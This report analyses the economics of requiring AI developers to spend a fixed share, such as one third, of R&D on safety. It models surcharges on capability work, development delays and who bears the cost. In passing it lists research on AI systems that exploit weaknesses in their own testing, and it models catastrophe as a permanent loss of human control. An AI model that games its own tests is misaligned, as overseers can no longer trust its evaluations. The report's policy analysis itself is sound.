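# Competitive and Economic Effects of Requiring AI Developers to Spend a Fixed Share on Safety

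## The one-third proposal and what it would bind

A safety spending requirement obliges companies building artificial intelligence (AI) to spend at least a set fraction of some budget on making their systems safe. No government appears to have enacted one for AI. The most commonly proposed fraction is one third, which a group of scientists first called for. In October 2026 a California state senator, Josh Becker, proposed writing some fraction into law.

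The proposal's economic effects depend on how developers would otherwise spend the money. Much of their research effort goes to *capability work*, meaning research and training meant to make AI systems more powerful, as distinct from safety work and serving customers. Skilled researchers are scarce, as is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. A legal minimum for safety spending would therefore make capability work more expensive, reduce the amount of it, or both. How much more expensive it would become, and for whom, depends on details that neither the scientists nor Becker have publicly settled.

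### The call for one third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors (2024) call on "major tech companies and public funders" to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to the open research problems the paper lists and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They describe this share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". They first circulated the appeal as a preprint in October 2023, and *Science* published a revised version in May 2024.

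The proposal requests an allocation but sets no deadline, auditor, penalty or definition of an AI R&D budget. Half of it concerns public funders, whom a law on developers would not cover. The paper does recommend that governments adopt binding measures, including mandatory risk assessments, liability for foreseeable harms, licences for exceptionally capable systems, and "safety cases", in which developers must demonstrate that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Neither these measures nor the recommendations to governments in the University of Oxford's accompanying press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, include a spending mandate. Two co-authors came closer to proposing one in the press release. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, said that a third "should be the minimum", and Frank Hutter, a computer scientist, said that the right regulation would give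 industry economic incentives to shift resources towards safety.

Bengio and colleagues want governments to adopt requirements that tighten automatically when AI systems reach certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Any fixed share fits poorly with this part of the paper's plan because it doesn't change with capabilities. Under a flat one-third rule, a developer whose models are harmless would have to spend the same proportion as one whose models are dangerous, unless the law adds a test of who falls under it.

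The paper also contains no calculation for the one-third figure. Its evidence that safety is neglected is an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Publications are a poor measure of spending, since a company can spend heavily on safety and publish little of that work. The gap between 3 percent and 33 percent is therefore almost no guide to how much any particular developer would have to change its spending.

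The proposal also calls the one-third share for safety "comparable" to spending on capabilities, but the two are equal only if another third of the R&D budget goes to something else, such as product engineering. If the budget covers only safety and capability work, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. An appeal can leave this discrepancy unresolved, but a statute would have to settle it. If a company spends $2 billion on capability work and the rest of its R&D budget on safety, a rule of "one third of R&D" would require it to spend $1 billion on safety, while a rule of "as much as you spend on capabilities" would require $2 billion.

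What counts as safety work matters about as much as the fraction does. The paper's list of research problems is broad. It includes:

- overseeing systems that can exploit weaknesses in their own testing;
- making systems behave predictably in new situations;
- understanding the inner workings of models;
- testing for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, which here means whether a system is disposed to use those capabilities;
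- reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect;
- building defences against misuse.

A company would pay for some of this work anyway, because customers want reliable products. A developer that may count all of this work starts much closer to one-third than one that may count only, for example, research on keeping control of highly capable systems. Any given percentage therefore requires less new spending when more kinds of work count.

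### Senator Becker's bill

Becker's proposal is the nearest thing to a law on these lines. He is a Democrat from Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley, and chaired the state Senate's select committee on economic development and technological innovation at the time of Senator Josh Becker's office's *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order* (2025). According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, a local radio report, his Frontier AI Safety Act would make major AI developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable systems at a given time.)

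The percentage in the Becker bill is not public, and Becker does not appear to have released a bill text or a test for which developers count as major. The phrase "a percentage of their research" does not specify whether the share would be of money, compute or staff. Any model of the bill that uses one third therefore takes that figure from the scientists.

Becker had most likely announced the bill but could not file it until the new legislature convened in December. The headline of the KALW report has him about to introduce it, while the text has it already introduced. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* records that the legislative session ended on 31 August 2026. On 27 October Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was still promising a package of AI bills "as soon as we are back in session", according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call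 for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Becker was also hosting a two-day forum on what safety research exists and where the gaps are, which suggests that the bill's contents were not yet settled.

Support in Sacramento for a spending share is hard to gauge. Governor Gavin Newsom published his own recommendations on 18 November. The summary in Random Lengths News lists state-set safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors). It does not mention a spending share, although Hadfield was among the experts who advised on the report. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would sign or veto Becker's bill.

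Verification may be the hardest of the bill's requirements to carry out. California can build on two laws that Newsom recently signed, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of AI auditors. But both laws deal with assessing AI systems and models. Deciding whether a given training run was safety work or capability work is closer to tax accounting, and the people who can test a model for dangerous behaviour may not be the right people to do it.

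Federal law could also override parts of the bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has sent members of Congress a draft that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The reporting and verification duties in Becker's bill seem vulnerable to such a law. The spending requirement seems less vulnerable, but it would be of little use if nobody could check compliance.

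### An earlier promise, and the case for compulsion

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has already tried a voluntary fixed share. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had at times struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute that report.

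OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by a set date in 2023, and it kept buying more after that. Even if it had fully kept the pledge, the share of its compute going to safety could have shrunk. If its total compute had tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been about 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two. A statute meant to hold a developer at 20 percent would have to define the share as a percentage of the developer's current compute.

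One explanation for OpenAI's broken promise, and the one that supports regulation, is competition. Bengio and colleagues argue that, until safety research makes real progress, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or risk "falling behind competitors who are willing to take more risks". A company that devotes compute to safety has less with which to keep up with its rivals. Some legislators reason in the same way. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, three of them asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up, which makes sense only if no company will slow down alone. But OpenAI's managers may simply have thought that the compute was better used elsewhere, regardless of competition, and one broken pledge is not enough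 evidence to show which explanation is right. The answer matters for policy because companies might welcome a rule that bound all of them if competition was the cause, but would resist it and look for ways round it if they simply disagreed about how to use the compute.

A legal minimum for safety spending resembles the capital requirements imposed on banks. Under the international standards that the Basel Committee first agreed in 1988, a bank must fund itself with capital (chiefly its shareholders' money) worth at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with less capital can earn more for its owners in good years, while depositors and taxpayers bear part of the loss in bad ones. Its rivals feel pressure to match it, so regulators impose one ratio on every bank. The case for a minimum safety share is much the same, with developers under pressure to cut safety research instead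 of capital. But capital is a source of funding that the bank can lend out and that absorbs losses when loans go bad, whereas safety spending is an expense. Once the developer has spent the money, the only protection it has bought is whatever the research produced. Raising a bank's ratio therefore costs the difference between funding by shares and funding by debt, while raising a safety share costs the whole amount, less whatever the extra safety work is worth to the developer.

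### The terms of the calculation

A developer's *safety share* is its safety spending divided by the *base*, the total against which the law measures that spending. The base could be R&D spending, all compute or revenue. The *shortfall* is how far the developer's present safety share falls below the required one. If a developer has no shortfall, its only cost under the rule is proving that it complies.

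A developer's shortfall against a one-third rule depends on whether its safety share is measured against R&D compute or all compute. Suppose, as an illustrative reference case, that a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability work, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. (The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its own compute shares.) R&D compute is the first two categories, or 55 percent of the total, so the safety share of R&D compute is 5/55, or about 9 percent, and the shortfall is about 24 percentage points. Measured against all compute, the safety share is 5 percent and the shortfall is about 28 points.

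Although the two shortfalls are similar, the one-third rule requires nearly twice as much safety compute when the base is all compute as when it is R&D alone. If the developer leaves its other work unchanged and buys extra compute for safety until it complies, the R&D base requires safety to grow from 5 units to 25, a third of the new total of 75. With all compute as the base, safety has to grow to 47.5 units because the customers' 45 units also count in the total.

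The *threshold* is the size above which the rule applies, measured in revenue, R&D spending or training compute. California's existing frontier law, for instance, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Coverage* is full if the rule binds every developer able to compete at the frontier and partial if it binds only some of them. A high threshold can exempt hundreds of small companies and still leave coverage full if none of them could catch the leaders. A California statute with no threshold would still have only partial coverage if it could not bind a capable developer in, say, China.

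### The questions in order

An assessment of a one-third rule, or of any other fraction, has to answer the following questions. The early answers feed the later ones.

1. By what percentage does the rule raise the full cost of a dollar of capability work, given the developer's present safety share and the base?
2. Who ends up paying: shareholders, customers, staff, or the suppliers of chips and computing capacity? And how far does the developer cut capability work in response?
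3. Do industries that already live under legally required spending shares behave as that forecast implies? Relabelling of existing spending is the thing to look for.
4. How does the burden compare between a large developer, a small one and one that has yet to enter the market?
5. How much of the activity that covered developers give up reappears where the rule does not apply?
6. If the rule covers every developer able to compete at the frontier, does it slow the race between them?
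7. If it covers only some, does it change who leads?
8. Which rate, base and threshold would do the most for safety at a cost that lawmakers are prepared to accept?

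## Calculating the implied tax on capability work

Any estimate of the tax starts with what developers already spend on safety, and the evidence on that is poor. No leading developer appears to report safety spending as a separate item in its accounts. The available figures are mostly for compute or staff, and the best come from one company.

### What developers spend on safety now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, describes how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12 percent within the part of that R&D that AI systems drove. Anthropic counted alignment, evaluation tests and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) as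 safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

Both percentages describe the same company in the same week, and the larger is double the smaller only because its base is narrower. Both are also rough, and Anthropic calls them conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the 6 percent depends on best-effort labels for a single week. In such a short period, one big training run could distort the result by pushing the safety share down.

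Safety's share of compute is probably smaller than its share of the research budget. Anthropic warned that some safety research relies more on expert staff than on chips. Suppose that a developer spends 70 percent of its R&D money on compute and 30 percent on people, and that safety takes 6 percent of the compute but 15 percent of the payroll. (These figures are invented, apart from the 6 percent.) Safety then takes 8.7 percent of the budget. The developer would fall further short of a required share if the law counted compute rather than money.

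Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering doesn't seem to settle the matter. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in the draft prospectus but acknowledged that safety competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. In the public version, released on 26 October 2026 and quoted by Gan, Anthropic explains that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so the company may not keep the accounts that a spending rule would need.

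The filing does help estimate the size of the base. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 percent of it, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent, and free access to Claude accounted for the rest. If the July week was typical, safety took roughly $360 million of the $5.93 billion, compared with about $2 billion under a one-third share. The true base is probably somewhat smaller, because some internal use is unrelated to research.

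Some of what Anthropic gives up for safety would not appear in these numbers. The company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Such a delay can cost a lot in lost sales, but it requires no spending on compute or salaries, so a developer that improves safety mainly by waiting would get no credit for it under a spending rule.

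Staff counts give lower shares. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It identified 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 percent, as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports. The total includes sales staff, lawyers and all other employees, so the share among researchers must be higher unless much of the safety staff works outside research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but none would supply its own. Anthropic argued that the count of 119 for its safety staff left out many people whose daily work is reducing risks, because it spreads that work across its teams. That may well be true, but an auditor would struggle to check such a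 claim.

Some evidence exists on other developers' total R&D spending, but little on how they split it. According to Gan, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that R&D made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. OpenAI's old pledge of 20 percent is no guide to its present share, since the company has never published what it delivered.

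A narrower definition of safety work would clearly lower all these shares, though it is hard to say by how much. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a definition meant for a limit on capability compute. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to draw correctly and prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work, because a loophole would be worse than restricting some harmless research. If auditors could not agree on what "narrow safety activities" are, they would consider counting those as capability work too. That caution makes sense for a limit, but under a spending floor it would leave a developer with little or nothing that counted towards its share. By contrast, a statute that accepted everything on Bengio and colleagues' list might put some developers at 20 percent or more before they changed anything.

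*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) proposes regular reports that could provide better data. Companies would classify their compute as AI R&D, safety R&D or serving outside users, and third-party auditors would check the classification. Until such reports exist, 3 to 12 percent of R&D is a reasonable range for a leading developer's safety share, under an ordinary definition of safety work. The range is based largely on Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the safety-minded company, so the figure for other developers could easily be nearer the bottom.

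### The surcharge on a dollar of capability work

The reference developer's safety share is 9.1 percent of R&D (5 units of compute out of 55), which lies between Anthropic's two figures. Gan assumes the same division of compute. R&D receives 55 percent of total compute, which is lower than Anthropic's recent share and close to Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. When the law measures the safety share against R&D, only the 9.1 percent affects the tax rate, so the calculation omits the 45 percent of compute that serves customers.

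For every dollar this developer spends on capability work, it now spends 10 cents on safety, so the full cost of a dollar of capability work is $1.10. Under a one-third rule, it must spend 50 cents on safety for every dollar of capability work, which raises the full cost to $1.50. The *surcharge* is the percentage increase from $1.10 to $1.50, which is 36.4 percent.

The general formula follows in the same way. If safety has a share s of R&D, capability work has the remaining 1 − s, so one dollar of capability work comes with a total R&D bill of 1/(1 − s) dollars. Write s0 for the present share and r for the required one. Dividing the new bill by the old one gives:

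surcharge = (1 − s0) / (1 − r) − 1

If s0 is already at or above r, the surcharge is zero.

| Present safety share of R&D | 10% required | 20% required | 33.3% required | 50% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.8% | 21.3% | 45.5% | 94.0% |
| 6% | 4.4% | 17.5% | 41.0% | 88.0% |
| 9.1% (reference case) | 1.0% | 13.6% | 36.4% | 81.8% |
| 12% | 0 | 10.0% | 32.0% | 76.0% |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 60.0% |

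The surcharge rises faster than the required share. In the reference case, raising the share from 10 to 20 percent adds about 13 percentage points to the surcharge, while raising it from 40 to 50 percent adds about 30. This is because each increase in the share raises safety spending and shrinks the capability budget over which that spending is spread. A required share of 20 percent means 25 cents of safety spending per dollar of capability work, one-third means 50 cents, and one-half means a dollar. In the reference case, moving from one-third to one-half more than doubles the surcharge.

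Under a one-third rule, the surcharge on capability work cannot exceed 50 percent. A developer that now does no safety work would face this maximum, paying $1.50 for capability work that used to cost $1.00. This ceiling makes the poor evidence on current safety shares less of a problem. If a developer now spends between 3 and 12 percent on safety, its surcharge is between 32 and 46 percent, with higher current shares producing lower surcharges.

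The formula assumes that a developer's present safety spending grows and shrinks with its capability work. If the safety budget is instead fixed, one more dollar of capability work costs $1.00 today and $1.50 under the rule, a surcharge of 50 percent even for a developer that already does some safety work. Most developers probably fall somewhere in between, since new models require new tests, but the budget of an interpretability group may not depend on how much capability work the developer does.

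### What the developer gets back

Unlike an ordinary tax, safety work can benefit the company that pays for it. Customers want models that follow instructions, and a developer that catches a dangerous flaw before release avoids a lawsuit over it. The surcharge in the table therefore overstates the real burden.

The correction is simple if one knows how much the extra safety work is worth to the developer. The surcharge shrinks by the fraction of the extra spending that the developer gets back in better products or fewer accidents. In the reference case, the rule adds 40 cents of safety spending to each dollar of capability work. If the developer gets back 20 of those 40 cents, the net addition is 20 cents on a full cost of $1.10, and the surcharge falls from 36.4 to 18.2 percent.

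The first extra dollars will probably cost very little, because a developer that chose its safety budget freely should have stopped at the point where another dollar of safety was worth about as much to it as a dollar spent elsewhere. As the requirement rises, the developer runs out of safety projects that it would nearly have funded anyway, and it loses more on each extra dollar. If the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line from a full dollar at the present share to zero at a share of one-third, a developer required to spend one-third would recover half of its extra spending in value.

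A steeper fall seems likely, because a one-third rule asks the reference developer to do several times as much safety work as it does now. Gan assumes, without measurements to support it, that quadrupling safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast, partly because a developer learns much about safety without dedicated compute. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear. A developer that spends only to satisfy an auditor gains only the auditor's approval. The calculations below use the full 36.4 percent, so they err on the side of overstating the burden.

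### How far a developer would cut capability work

How much a surcharge reduces a developer's capability spending depends on the developer's *price elasticity of capability spending*, the percentage change in that spending when the full cost rises by 1 percent. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 1 percent rise in cost reduces capability spending by 0.5 percent. A developer with an elasticity of zero would pay the surcharge in full and leave its capability spending unchanged.

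For a rise as large as 36.4 percent, simply multiplying by the elasticity gives poor answers. (With an elasticity of −3 it would have the developer cutting its capability work by more than all of it.) The usual remedy is to assume that the elasticity stays constant along the way:

new capability spending = old capability spending × (1 + surcharge)^elasticity

With an elasticity of −0.5, for instance, capability spending is multiplied by 1.364^(−0.5), or 0.856 and falls from 50 units to 42.8. Safety spending must then be half of that, or 21.4 units.

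| Price elasticity | Capability work | Safety | Total R&D | Change in capability work | Change in total R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 50 | 5 | 55 | | |
| −0.5 | 42.8 | 21.4 | 64.2 | −14% | +17% |
| −1 | 36.7 | 18.3 | 55 | −27% | none |
| −2 | 26.9 | 13.4 | 40.3 | −46% | −27% |

With an elasticity of −1, the fall in capability work exactly offsets its higher cost, so the developer spends the same total and moves 13.3 units from capability work to safety. With −0.5, it increases its R&D budget to limit the cut to capability work. With −2, it finds research less worthwhile at the higher cost and reduces the whole budget.

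Safety spending rises in all three cases, but it rises most where the developer cuts capability work least. The response that produces the most safety research therefore slows development the least. This matters to legislatures because arguments for a spending rule usually combine the aims of increasing safety research and slowing development.

If safety work has private value, developers cut capability work by less. If the elasticity is −1 and developers recover half of the extra spending, capability work falls by 15 percent instead of 27, and total R&D rises by 15 percent.

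Economists usually estimate how R&D responds to its cost by studying tax credits, which lower the price of research, whereas a safety rule would raise it. Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed that literature in 2000. Economists often express the result as dollars of extra research per dollar of credit, where a ratio of one corresponds to an elasticity of about −1. Nobody appears to have made such an estimate for frontier AI developers, and estimates from other industries are unlikely to apply to them. A change in a tax credit generally alters the price of research by much less than a third. Most companies that claim these credits also buy laboratory equipment and hire staff in ordinary markets, where they can get more of both by spending more.

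Frontier developers cannot quickly buy more compute or easily buy less. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and says that customer demand has consistently exceeded what it can serve. It also owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For a year or more after a rule took effect, a developer's total compute would therefore be largely fixed, and the developer would mainly decide how to divide it between safety and capability work.

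That alone does not fix the elasticity at −1, because compute can move between research and customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue, nearly seven times the roughly $2.4 billion it spent on compute to serve paying customers. Such a developer could cut research further than the rule required and immediately sell the freed compute. But Anthropic could have sold more compute all along and chose not to. Gan infers that it values a unit of research compute above the revenue the unit would earn from customers. The inference seems right, but it concerns only the value of research at its present level. Elasticity depends on how fast that value drops as research expands, so a company can value its research highly and still cut it sharply when the price goes up.

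A shortage of money is unlikely to force a company like Anthropic to cut capability work. It held about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's account of the filing. Competitors' behaviour probably matters more. A developer that alone had to obey the rule would have strong reasons to protect its capability work, almost whatever the cost, for fear of being overtaken. If its rivals faced the same surcharge, it could let capability work fall with less risk of losing ground. The elasticity therefore depends partly on which developers the law covers, and an estimate from one setting could mislead if applied to the other.

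For the first year or two, −1 seems the most sensible assumption, mainly because it describes a developer that keeps its R&D compute unchanged and reallocates part of it to comply with the rule. After that, developers sign new contracts and investors reconsider how much to invest, so the response could be anywhere in the table.

### From spending to months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an equation for converting a fall in capability compute into an increase in development time. A 27 percent fall in compute does not mean that development takes 27 percent longer. Gan built the equation to study developers racing one another, but the conversion also works for a single developer.

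The equation covers the period from when an AI system can automate the engineering side of AI research to when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of all compute going to capability work. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and is a judgment about the future. In the equation, compute doubles every six months throughout. The pace of progress depends on how capable current models are, since better models help with research, and on how much compute the developer puts into capability work.

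The pace rises less than proportionally with compute. Gan sets the *research elasticity*, the percentage by which the pace rises when research compute rises by 1 percent, at 0.5, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. This differs from the price elasticity above, which describes a company's budget decisions. A developer's *research capacity* is defined here as its research compute raised to the power 0.5. Because compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every twelve.

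The calculation uses the fact that getting from the start to the finish takes the same accumulated research capacity however slowly the developer goes. In Gan's notation x0 is the old share of compute in capability work, x is the new one, and T is the new length in months. With his numbers the equation reads:

2^(T/12) = 1 + (x0/x)^0.5 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

For the reference developer under a one-third rule, with its R&D compute unchanged, the steps are as follows.

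1. Capability work falls from 50 percent of compute to two-thirds of 55 percent, or 36.7 percent. The ratio x0/x is 1.364, the same number as in the surcharge.
2. The square root of 1.364 is 1.168. At any given date the developer has 1/1.168 of its former research capacity, a loss of about 14 percent, so it needs 1.168 times as much accumulation to cover the same ground.
3. On the old path, the accumulation over 18 months is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83, in units that cancel out.
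4. Multiplying 1.83 by 1.168 gives 2.14, and adding 1 gives 3.14.
5. The remaining step is to find the T for which 2^(T/12) equals 3.14. The answer is about 19.8 months.

The rule therefore delays the end point by 1.8 months, or 10 percent. The delay is much smaller than the surcharge because diminishing returns turn a 27 percent cut in compute into a 14 percent cut in pace, and because compute grows over time, so a delayed developer does its later work with more chips and makes up part of the lost time. Most of the delay arises early. By the halfway point on Gan's capability scale, which the full-speed developer reaches after about 15 months, the slowed developer is already 1.6 months behind.

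If pace is instead proportional to compute, the research elasticity is 1 and research capacity doubles every six months, as compute does. The accumulation over 18 months is 2^3 − 1, or 7. Multiplying by 1.364 and adding 1 gives 10.5, and solving 2^(T/6) = 10.5 gives about 20.4 months. Doubling the research elasticity adds only about 0.6 months because compute growth now also helps the slowed developer more.

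The developer's budget decision matters more, at least over the range in the previous table:

| Price elasticity | Length with research elasticity 0.5 | Length with research elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 18 months | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 18.9 months | 19.2 months |
| −1 | 19.8 months | 20.4 months |
| −2 | 21.7 months | 22.9 months |

All of these figures depend on compute continuing to double every six months whatever the law requires. Gan describes that rate as a fast case. Anthropic's compute spending grew that quickly between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers, and spending is not the same as installed chips. With a research elasticity of 0.5, a one-third rule would stretch 18 months to about 21 if compute stopped growing altogether. The row for −2 is the most likely to understate the delay, because a developer that cut its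 R&D budget by a quarter would presumably order fewer chips too.

The rule causes a shorter delay if development would take less time without it. Gan cites recent forecasts with a median of between 9 and 18 months for the same stretch of development. If that stretch would take 9 months, the rule adds 1.1 months.

Safety work that also improves capabilities would shrink the delay further. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful for research. In one set of tests, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. The reference developer then finishes after 19.3 months instead of 19.8. A definition of safety work that counts much of this dual-purpose work therefore weakens the rule both by raising the developer's current safety share and by restoring some of the lost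 capability work.

A developer could avoid the delay entirely by taking the extra safety compute from customers. It could keep capability work at 50 percent, raise safety to 25 percent and cut the customers' share from 45 percent to 25 percent, which would satisfy the one-third rule. If the value of services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, as Gan assumes, customers would lose about a quarter of that value for as long as the arrangement lasted.

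## Working out who bears the cost

A spending rule requires the developer to pay, but the developer can respond by raising prices, offering less service, doing less research or accepting lower profits. Economists use *incidence* to mean who ends up bearing a cost, regardless of who is legally required to pay it. The cost of this rule could fall on the developer's capability work, its customers, its investors, or the researchers and chip suppliers whose pay and prices change. Capability work isn't anyone's income, so when a developer cuts it, the cost falls on future customers, who wait longer for better models, and on investors if a rival pulls ahead.

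### How the base steers the cost

Suppose that the reference developer's total compute is fixed at 100 units, as it roughly would be for the first year. A one-third rule then leaves it with choices between these extremes:

| | Capability work | Safety | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| One-third of R&D, customers protected | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 |
| One-third of R&D, capability work protected | 50 | 25 | 25 |
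| One-third of all compute, customers protected | 21.7 | 33.3 | 45 |
| One-third of all compute, capability work protected | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

With R&D as the base, protecting 13.3 units of capability work takes 20 units from customers, because each unit of capability work requires half a unit of safety work. With all compute as the base, the developer must spend 33.3 units on safety however it divides the rest, so each unit saved for capability work takes one from customers. The R&D base therefore pushes the cuts towards capability work. The all-compute base requires more safety work but doesn't favour either use.

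Fully protecting Anthropic's capability work looks impractical under either base. Anthropic spent about $3.0 billion on compute for paying and free customers in the first half of 2026. It spent about $5.6 billion on capability work, assuming that safety took 6 percent of the remaining compute spending and that all internal use counts as research. Maintaining that capability spending would have left about $0.6 billion for customer compute under an R&D base and $0.4 billion under an all-compute base.

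The base also affects prices once developers can buy more compute. Under an R&D base, answering one more customer's question creates no new safety obligation, so the developer has little direct reason to charge more. Under an all-compute base, each extra dollar of serving compute requires 50 cents of safety compute. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving compute for each dollar of sales, so the rule would add about 7 cents of safety compute per dollar of sales. If the law instead required developers to spend one-third of revenue on safety, each extra dollar of sales would require 33 cents of safety spending, much like a sales tax.

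### Who should pay, in Gan's model

In a paper on allocating compute, Gan examines whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. A regulator in the model tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, during the 18-month development period described earlier. No capability milestone may slip by more than 12 months, and customers may lose only a limited amount of service, called the *service budget*. In the main case, this budget is 11.5 percent of the service customers would otherwise have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. If capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, safety's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent within that budget, while customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent.

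The two sources of compute can be compared by how much service customers lose. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking it from capability research reduces their service later, because it delays both better models and the date when capability research ends and frees its compute. The *value of finishing* is the service that customers gain if capability research ends a month earlier.

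Slowing capability research also affects the risk directly. Safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability arrives, but developers spend longer operating systems at each dangerous level. With Gan's numbers, the extra research time matters more, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more risk than a point taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking the compute from customers would remove more risk.

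The threshold between the two sources follows from these quantities. Starting from the allocation with 14.8 percent for safety, and measuring service in the units of Gan's index:

1. Taking one percentage point of compute from customers costs them 0.393 units of service.
2. A point from capability research removes 25 percent more risk, so it is equally good value at a cost of 0.491 units.
3. The later arrival of better models uses up 0.297 of those units, leaving about 0.195 for the cost of finishing late.
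4. The point delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days, in which customers of the slowed developer receive about 0.567 units of service. The two sources break even if a finished developer would have provided 34.3 percent more.
5. Service rises with the square root of compute, so 34.3 percent more service requires 1.804 times as much compute. Customers have 35.2 percent in this allocation, and 1.804 times that is 63.5 percent.

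Customers are therefore the cheaper source if more than 63.5 percent of compute can serve them once capability research ends. Below that share, capability research is the cheaper source. In Gan's two main cases, customers can use either all the freed compute, which raises their share to 95 percent, or none of it, which leaves their share at 45 percent. The actual share depends on whether chips installed for training can quickly be switched to other work. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as a single interchangeable pool but also warns that it could be left with infrastructure unsuited to its needs.

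If the developer protects capability work, a one-third rule hurts customers much more than Gan's main case does. Customers lose about 39 percent of their service if their share of compute falls to 16.7 percent, compared with about a quarter if it falls to 25 percent. As customers lose compute, each further unit becomes more valuable to them, and the threshold rises, reaching 95 percent when their share is down to 22 percent. Under the all-compute base, the last part of the cut, from 22 to 16.7 percent, should therefore come from capability research instead, even if customers could eventually use every freed chip.

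Gan also finds that if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, taking safety compute from it does less harm than taking it from customers, regardless of what customers can use later. Losing a percentage point of compute delays a large research programme less than a small one. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That is above the threshold, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability work. The equivalent figure for 2025 was at least 62 percent, just below the threshold.

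The 73 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes free users, internal use and safety research. Tom's Hardware estimates the share without free users at 66 percent or more. If safety takes 6 percent of that, about 62 percent remains for capability research and internal use. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of the line, as Gan acknowledges. The case for slowing capability work is stronger at Anthropic than at the reference developer, but the accounts don't settle it.

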